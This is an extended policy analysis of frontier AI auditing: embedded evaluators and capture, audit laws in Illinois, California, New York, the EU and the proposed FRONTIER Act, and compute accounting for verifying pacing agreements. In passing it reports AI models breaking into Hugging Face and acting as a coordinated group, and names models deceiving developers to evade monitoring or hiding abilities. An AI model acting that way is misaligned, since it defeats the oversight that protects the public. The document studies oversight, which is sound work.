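Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for putting evaluators inside companies. Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. According to Apollo, such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A final test also can't show whether the company's monitoring covers every place where models run.

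An embedded evaluator can also work faster because they already know the company's systems. They can ask for a log and question the engineer about it the next day, while an outsider might first spend a week working out which log to ask for. Von Arx told NPR that employees also help evaluators find their blind spots.

Chiodo thinks that auditors with a desk and a badge at the company they audit will go to staff drinks on Fridays and befriend the people they are supposed to criticize. Edwards called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Even an honest auditor who has come to like and respect a team may accept an explanation that a stranger would have questioned.

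The precedent Amodei cited, of bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, also supports Chiodo and Edwards. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine its supervision of banks. In his 2009 report, Beim found that the New York Fed's staff had deferred too much to the banks, and one employee told him they had seen the capture set in within three weeks. Those examiners had advantages that METR lacks: the Federal Reserve paid them, the law gave them access, and banks could not make them leave.

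In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. As evidence of closeness, he quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants with similar ties would probably have to step aside. His point about authority is clearly correct. His point about closeness is harder to judge, because METR has published conclusions that embarrassed Anthropic, and nobody can know what it would have written if its ties there were weaker.

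The companies have answered part of this criticism. Anthropic has its rule against holding equity, and OpenAI's protocols set cooling-off periods and require assessors to disclose conflicts. These rules cover money and future jobs but not friendship, which is harder to regulate. Companies and evaluators could also rotate embedded staff every few months and have colleagues who have never worked at the company review their conclusions.

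Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, also suggests that evaluators publish their evidence and methods. Outside scientists could then judge the quality of their work, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. This would counter capture whatever its cause. But heavy redaction would make it harder to check the auditor as well as the company.

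### Who would check the auditors?

The White House accord requires an independent auditor or evaluator but doesn't define one. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could meet this requirement with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of auditors' work. She also suggests accreditation, in which a separate body checks that an audit firm is competent and impartial before the firm's certificates count.

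Accreditation already exists for a narrower job. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify a company's system for managing AI. These firms check whether the company has sensible procedures and follows them. Meeting the standard doesn't qualify a firm to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities. Experts disagree about how to do that, so an accreditor would struggle to test whether a firm is competent to do it.

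After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to oversee the auditors of companies listed on American stock markets. The board registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can fine or ban them. Listed companies and brokers fund it through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members. The law that created the board also banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It required a committee of each company's independent directors to choose the auditor, though the company still pays for the audit.

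This system has a mixed record. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors pick many audits because the audits look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A board for AI auditors could find and punish careless work in the same way, but it would need inspectors who understand frontier models.

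Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body in July 2026. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes it as a US-led organization modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American stockbrokers' self-regulatory body. By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. Elon Musk suggested that developers, including several Chinese ones, test each other's models.

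A body of this kind would have money and expertise, and it could update its tests faster than a government agency. But its members would be writing the standards for their own products. The American nuclear industry has had some success with a similar arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades each plant using teams that include engineers from other companies' plants. The grades affect what a plant pays for insurance. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that the institute worked because an accident anywhere would hurt every company, and because it could turn to the government regulator when a company refused to improve.

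AI developers meet the first of these conditions to some extent, since a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring restrictions on all of them. But nuclear plants mostly weren't competing for the same customers, so their engineers could share methods freely. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would learn things that OpenAI could use to compete with it.

Insurers could pay for audits instead. An insurer has little reason to hire a lenient auditor, because it needs to know the real risk of damage it will have to cover. American fire insurers financed the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s. For AI, Desai describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a startup that insures AI agents. The offering combines an ordinary examination of a company's controls with technical tests that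 auditors repeat every quarter.

Insurance is less suited to the worst risks. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, an insurer loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $100 billion one, so it has no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger one. Insurers also have little data for pricing AI disasters, so they might refuse to cover them.

Many of the people who propose rules for auditors would benefit from them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, as she discloses in her article. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) similarly argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from cheaper and less careful competitors. Evaluators such as Apollo, who argue for embedding, stand to gain access and influence from it. Their proposals shouldn't be dismissed for this reason, since people who do a job often know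 best how others do it badly, but the qualifications they suggest deserve a close look. Requiring an accounting license would send the work to accounting firms, while requiring published research on AI deception would favor Apollo and METR. Desai thinks audits need both kinds of expertise, which seems right.

### Too few qualified people

None of these schemes can work without qualified auditors. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. People with that expertise can earn far more by building models.

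The shortage of auditors is already visible in the agreements. METR is working at Anthropic and OpenAI, and it investigated the Hugging Face incident and assessed four companies in early 2026. If METR has a blind spot, it will probably miss the same thing at every company it examines. METR has six staff at Anthropic and Apollo has six at OpenAI, and each team is trying to understand an organization with thousands of employees.

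Stricter independence rules would make the shortage of auditors worse, at least at first. Former employees of frontier developers are among the best candidates because they know where to look, but they often have friends at the company they left or own shares in it. A long ban on returning to the industry would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also put off young researchers who want to keep that option. It would probably be better to require auditors to sell their shares and to bar them from auditing their former employer for a year or two, while letting them audit its rivals.

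Companies could also use scarce experts more carefully. EconoTimes reports that Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators, and that its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Once experts have designed a good test, less specialized staff can rerun it on each new model, leaving the experts free to investigate what the test doesn't cover. Pooled funding would also help if it were committed for several years, because an organization that knows its income can train people instead of competing for the few already qualified.

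## Laws that require audits, and what happens after a bad finding

A frontier developer that invites evaluators in can usually decide what they examine and when they leave. Illinois limited that freedom in July 2026, when it became the first American state to require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Other governments require companies to publish safety documents, regulate auditors without requiring audits, or are still studying the question.

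### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers "large frontier developers." A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The operation count includes later fine-tuning.

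From January 1, 2028, these companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including safeguards, internal use, the security of model weights, and danger thresholds, which the company sets itself.

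The auditor mainly checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains these rules, rather than whether the framework is adequate. That section also requires a report with each new model, regular summaries to the state of any assessment of the risks from internal use, and truthful public statements about risk. The audit doesn't have to cover incident reporting, because that duty is in a different section.

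The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of them have enough authority. The report also lists the audit's methods, the kinds of information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest.

The company must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may forbid copying and note-taking and insist that the auditor read everything on its premises. The Act does not mention interviews or access to the models, so an auditor who wants either may have to negotiate for it.

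Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting firm that sells services built on a developer's model could audit that developer.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions and must describe and justify them as far as it safely can. But the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, and neither does the White House accord.

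Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can seek them. In an earlier text of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly, the penalties apply to a company that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement or breaks its own framework. A first fine for skipping the audit might cost a company no more than an AAL-2 audit.

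### California, New York and Virginia

California's main law on frontier AI is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026. It uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as the Illinois Act. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) adds that the law protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. An earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

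New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to resemble SB 53, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The act doesn't require an audit either. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three states use the same core template.

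The template defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 injured nobody, so the companies might not have had to report them under these laws. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to ensure adequate reporting of serious incidents.

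California passed two more laws in September 2026, both about auditors. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example over a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity. But the final text does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

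The other law creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. After that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a lab that only tests what a model can do might not have to register. Registered auditors can't seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from working there for 12 months after the audit, which would have done more to discourage them from trying to please a future employer.

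As introduced, Virginia's HB 797 would have let the state's information technology agency license IVOs, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The version that passed only asks the General Assembly's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether to create a framework for IVOs and, if so, whether licensing is feasible. The commission's report is due by November 1, 2026. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027, according to its *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

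### Outside evaluation in the EU code

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk." It presumes that a model has such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

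Signatories agree to test each of these models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. The second exception is important because evaluators are scarce. After release, signatories also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

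These evaluations cover models, and the code doesn't require a yearly audit of the company. The results go into a report for the EU's AI Office, and the public gets a summary only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The EU therefore requires more technical testing than Illinois but guarantees the public less information about what outsiders found.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the most ambitious American proposal. It also uses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but adds two tiers for larger companies, based on their revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

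Every large developer would need a yearly compliance audit much like Illinois's, but the auditor would also have access to "personnel" and "systems." A very large developer would also have to retain a licensed IVO for ongoing assessment, with a report at least every six months. The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, including for models that only the company's staff use. No other American law or bill described here requires an outsider to judge adequacy.

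A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs, write minimum requirements for frameworks, and could order extra assessments, for example after an incident. Applicants for a license would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing their tests and methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if technology made those methods obsolete.

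An IVO would also lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This would give the IVO a strong reason to report problems, even if the developer is paying it.

The weakest part of the bill is its definition of "adequate." It treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. To apply this test, an IVO would have to estimate a probability much like those that Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable to guide policy. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree, and a developer with a very profitable model could argue that its benefits justify a lot of risk.

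The bill would also bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on developers for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of this clause. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and apply general laws such as negligence law.

The exchange could be bad for safety. The bar on state laws would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the duty to retain an IVO would begin up to a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. If an administration never issued a license, that duty would never begin, and states could not impose a similar duty themselves. The yearly compliance audits would still start a year after the bill became law.

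As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It showed no action since July 23, when the House referred the bill to two committees. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The laws side by side

| | Duty | Standard | Auditor | Frequency | Publication | Consequence |
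|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers hire an auditor | The Act's rules and the company's own framework | Competent third party with no financial interest in the company | Yearly from 2028 | Summary and redacted report | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | The company's own framework | None required | Framework reviewed yearly | Framework and model reports | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
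| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | The company's own framework | None required | Framework reviewed yearly | Framework and model reports | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | None for developers; the state writes criteria for IVOs | Criteria due by January 2028 | A designated IVO, if a company wants one | IVOs report to the state yearly | The criteria | An IVO can lose its designation |
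| California AB 1405 | Auditors register | Rules on independence and conduct | Any registered auditor | Yearly registration fee | Registry entries | Removal from the registry; referral to the attorney general |
| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission studies IVOs | None yet | None yet | Once | Report to legislators | None |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluation of models with systemic risk | The code's rules for testing | Qualified independent evaluator | Each new model, with exceptions | Summary where necessary | Under the AI Act, fines, restrictions or withdrawal |
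| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill) | Compliance audit | The company's own framework | Competent third party with no financial interest in the company | Yearly | Summary and redacted report | Fine of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (bill) | Continuing assessment as well | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Licensed IVO | At least every six months | Summary and redacted report | Fine of up to $1 million a day; emergency order if danger is imminent |

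### After a bad finding

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer released a model before finishing the biological weapons tests that its framework requires. In Illinois, the auditor would describe this as a material deviation and recommend a remedy. The developer would publish the redacted report, and the attorney general could sue for breach of the framework. But the audit provisions don't require the developer to follow the recommendation or withdraw the model. The developer could also drop the tests from its framework, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

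The attorney general might not see all the evidence either, because the version the Act entitles the state to receive is also redacted. A lawsuit would probably force the company to disclose more, but the state would first have to suspect that it needed to sue.

In California or New York, the problem might go undiscovered because nobody has to look for it. If a whistleblower reported it, the attorney general could seek a fine. SB 813 would matter only if someone sued the developer. AB 1405 penalizes auditors for their own misconduct but doesn't penalize developers for what auditors find.

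The EU code can delay a release because signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they set in advance. They must take the outside evaluation into account. If the AI Office disagrees with a company's judgment, the Commission can investigate, order safeguards, and restrict or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, which is 300 times the maximum first fine in Illinois.

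The FRONTIER Act would give a very large developer a strict timetable:

1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't suppress it or negotiate over the final wording.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
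4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends that opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

A developer that missed a deadline could be fined up to $1 million a day. One that replied on time but refused to change anything might not be fined, because the bill lets the Under Secretary decide through regulations when correction is mandatory. If officials thought the developer had redacted too much, the Under Secretary could read the full report and rule on the redactions. This would provide the outside referee that the private agreements with evaluators lack, at least for an IVO's reports.

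If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days while the developer contested the order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

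Most bad findings would be much less serious than an imminent catastrophe. A skipped test means nobody knows how dangerous the model is, which is a good reason to pause a release but might not prove imminent danger. The bill provides a strong response to emergencies but no automatic hold on a model with unfinished tests.

### Should an audit protect a company in court?

One way to get companies to accept audits is to offer them protection from lawsuits. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version of the bill that did this. If someone sued over an injury or property damage caused by an AI model that a designated private body had certified, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care. The person suing could still have won by proving otherwise.

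Supporters of this kind of protection can point out that it costs the public nothing up front and rewards careful companies. It also helps with adverse selection, since a careless developer couldn't get the certificate. A company that knows what the law requires can plan its safety spending, instead of waiting for a jury to decide years later what would have been reasonable.

The case against the presumption is stronger while audits are immature. An injured person usually can't see a developer's records, so evidence to overcome the presumption would be hard to get. A certificate might be based on three weeks of testing an earlier version. Companies would also have a new reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and the Gujarat trial suggests that some would find one. Once certified, a developer would gain less from exceeding the standard.

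Legislators dropped the presumption. Under the final law, an audit done to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. This seems a sensible compromise, because a jury can consider how thorough the audit was and whether it covered the failure that caused the harm.

The FRONTIER Act would protect the IVO instead of the developer. People harmed by a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without protection, a small nonprofit might refuse the work, because one claim could bankrupt it. But victims could not sue an IVO for carelessness, so the threat of losing its license would have to deter it from being careless.

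### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, and the results have been discouraging. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year and post a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often, which gives an impact ratio. If a tool passes 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

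For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18, or about 5 percent, and the required notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. If a company concludes that its recruiters make the real decisions, it doesn't have to post an audit or explain why it hasn't. Outsiders therefore can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

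Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results could also have decided that the law didn't apply to them, or stopped using the tool before they had to post anything. Posting a bad ratio doesn't violate Local Law 144, which requires the audit but sets no passing score. The employer might still face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

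The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. In two years, the responsible agency had received only two complaints about hiring tools. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but the Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones. Operators at the city's helpline also misdirected 75 percent of the auditors' test calls about such tools. Relying on complaints was a poor choice for this law, because job applicants rarely know that software rejected them.

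The laws on frontier AI avoid some of these problems. They cover companies based on training operations and revenue, which are harder to dispute than whether a tool "substantially" assists a recruiter, although the state still depends on the company's own count of its operations. One official could also check whether each large developer had posted its audit, because there are so few of them. But companies keep considerable discretion over what their frameworks promise and what they redact. An attorney general who waited for complaints would probably learn as little as New York City did.

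### Objections to mandatory audits

The trade association Chamber of Progress opposed Virginia's original bill, saying it added complexity "without clear evidence of improved consumer protection or public safety." The evidence is indeed thin. Local Law 144 shows that a mandate can achieve little, and the Gujarat trial found real benefits but tested better rules for audits that were already mandatory. Together they suggest that the benefit depends on who picks the auditor, who decides whether the law applies, and whether a regulator acts on the results. The Illinois Act does fairly well on who decides whether it applies, but it lets the company pick the auditor.

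Cost is a weaker objection for companies this large. A $1 million audit is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the Illinois Act covers. Staff time and leaks could cost more than the fee, but much smaller companies manage similar burdens from financial audits.

Legislators may be requiring audits before anyone knows how to do them well, which is more worrying. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," but no such standards yet exist for frontier AI safety. California's criteria for IVOs are due the day the Illinois audits begin, and its registry is due a year later. Early auditors may therefore settle on whatever is easy to check, and companies would then resist anything stricter. Ziosi and colleagues describe a general dilemma in which acting early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves society exposed.

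Lawmakers can partly address the lack of mature standards by starting with questions that auditors can already settle, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised. They can also make a law's standards easy to revise. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would have the Under Secretary review the requirements for frameworks every year. Waiting for standards to mature is also a problem, because auditors develop standards largely by doing audits, and few companies volunteer to be audited.

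Mandates could also entrench large companies, which already have compliance departments and can help write standards that suit them. The revenue thresholds protect small developers from this, but a well-funded lab that sold nothing would escape the audit requirements in both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, however powerful its internal models were. The FRONTIER Act also lets officials raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, so dangerous models could fall below it as training becomes more efficient. A test based on capability, or on spending alone, would catch more of these models.

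Companies also object to conflicting state rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork," and a national developer faces different deadlines for reporting the same incident. But the state laws share most definitions, and a company can meet all the deadlines by following the shortest. Developers can also comply with the Illinois Act by following an equivalent federal law, once the state has designated one that requires independent audits.

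It would be safer to keep the state rules in force until the first federal IVOs are operating, even though a single federal law would be simpler still and the FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessments are better than anything the states require. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, and Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, defends state action in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, saying Washington is "unable or unwilling" to act.

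## Checking limits that rival companies or countries agree on

American laws on frontier AI don't limit how fast companies may improve their models, and they have little force in China. A general slowdown would need an agreement among competitors or their governments, and the parties would want much better evidence of compliance than companies give the public today.

Filters make a company's own model safer whatever its rivals do, but slowing down may achieve nothing if rivals carry on, because the company loses customers and a rival releases the dangerous model anyway. Each company does best commercially if it secretly continues while the others comply with the agreed limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that states have the same problem. A state that limits itself alone could end up at a strategic disadvantage, so it may refuse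 to do so if it can't trust the others.

Checks must catch cheating often enough that it doesn't pay. Suppose a company gains *g* if it cheats undetected and loses *l* if it is caught, and the probability of getting caught is *p*. Cheating pays if (1 − *p*)*g* > *pl*, or equivalently if *p* < *g*/(*g* + *l*). If a secret head start is worth $10 billion and the penalty is $20 billion, the checks need to catch just over a third of cheats to remove the incentive. If the penalty is $3 million, the highest fine in Illinois, they need to catch more than 99.9 percent. They also need to catch cheats early, since a company exposed a year later may keep its lead.

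### Amodei's plan to slow down together

On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. The other was that the models that broke into Hugging Face had worked together as a devoted group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally misaligned group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

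Amodei does not want to halt training. He thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would let researchers greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress." Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.
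3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that they would start with deals in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

He calls the evaluators the key to verifying any slowdown, and Anthropic adopted that step at once, on terms it later settled with METR.

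Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed with him within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier developers have also signed a statement asking for the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). But President Trump indicated he wasn't interested, and China's foreign ministry called the proposal "fearmongering."

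Some critics think the plan mainly serves the companies. Trent argues that slowing the frontier protects the firms already there. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but doubts that evaluators can restrain a company without government power behind them. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company employees beside them to end up applying for jobs at the company.

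The suspicion about motives is reasonable, since a limit that keeps companies in their current positions benefits whoever is ahead. But a slowdown could make AI safer even if the suspicion is correct, and a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would have little reason to let outsiders check its own compliance. A more practical difficulty is that nobody has defined the limit. Leicht notes that the industry would first have to agree on whether "paced" development refers to what models can do, how companies allocate their computing power, or how they divide resources between running current models and building new ones.

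At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

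*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) backs several of Amodei's legislative ideas, including letting states pass stricter laws, but calls even Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate."

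Fourteen days is short, but the promise is easier to check than most because it specifies a required action and a duration. Evaluators inside Anthropic could check the usage logs for who used the new model and why. They would still have to judge which models advance the frontier, and whether a researcher who used the model to fix code was working on safety or capabilities. OpenAI, a competitor, can't see the logs and would have to trust the evaluators.

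### Compute accounting

Rivals need something to measure that doesn't depend on such judgments. A large training run keeps thousands of expensive chips busy for weeks, and chips are easier to count than good intentions. Compute accounting uses this to confirm what a company trained and ran, and the two highest assurance levels for audits depend on it. It has four steps:

1. **Inventory.** The company lists every AI chip it owns or rents, with its serial number and location. The auditor compares the list with manufacturers' sales records and cloud contracts, then looks for a random sample of the chips in person. If the auditor finds all of 300 randomly chosen chips, the 3/*n* rule puts the missing share below about 1 percent. The sample can't reveal chips that the company left off the list, which is why the auditor needs the sales records.
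2. **Logs of use.** Software records when each chip was busy, on which job and how hard it worked. Since the company runs the machines, the logs need protection against later editing.
3. **Matching.** The company declares each training run, including the size of the model, the amount of data, the dates and the chips. The auditor estimates how many operations the run needed and compares this with the logs.
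4. **Search for unexplained use.** The auditor asks the company to account for whatever is left over, and examines the code or reruns part of the job if the answer is unconvincing.

The estimate in step 3 relies on a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more per parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those are counted.

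Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) operations, or roughly 10²⁶, which is the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, it performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, and the run takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A company with 100,000 chips would finish in about 29 days, but one with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years, so an agreement could ignore small operators.

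Now suppose the logs show that all 100,000 chips spent 40 days on this run. That is 11 days more than the run should have taken, enough for another 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The company might have trained a second model in secret. It might instead have had to restart the run after crashes, or its chips might have sustained only 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, in which case the declared run explains all 40 days.

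The auditor therefore has to know quite precisely how fast the chips actually ran. An error of 10 percent across 100,000 chips adds up to 3.65 million chip-days in a year, which is more than enough to hide a run of 10²⁶ operations. Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem how to estimate the efficiency with which a given job should run on a given set of chips.

Limits would be easier to check if companies declared their training plans in advance. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that they state a model's expected training dates, number of operations, data and capability, as well as where the chips are. Auditors could check these figures against each other, because researchers know roughly how capability grows with data and computing power. If a company declares a month of training on a huge cluster but predicts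 only a modestly capable model, the auditor has a reason to ask questions. Companies could give the sensitive figures to their governments instead of to each other, which Belfield thinks would also avoid problems with competition law.

### What a count of operations misses

Better algorithms let a company train an equally capable model with fewer operations. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and a company could build it without coming near the limit. AI that speeds up research could shorten that time. The parties would have to keep negotiating lower limits.

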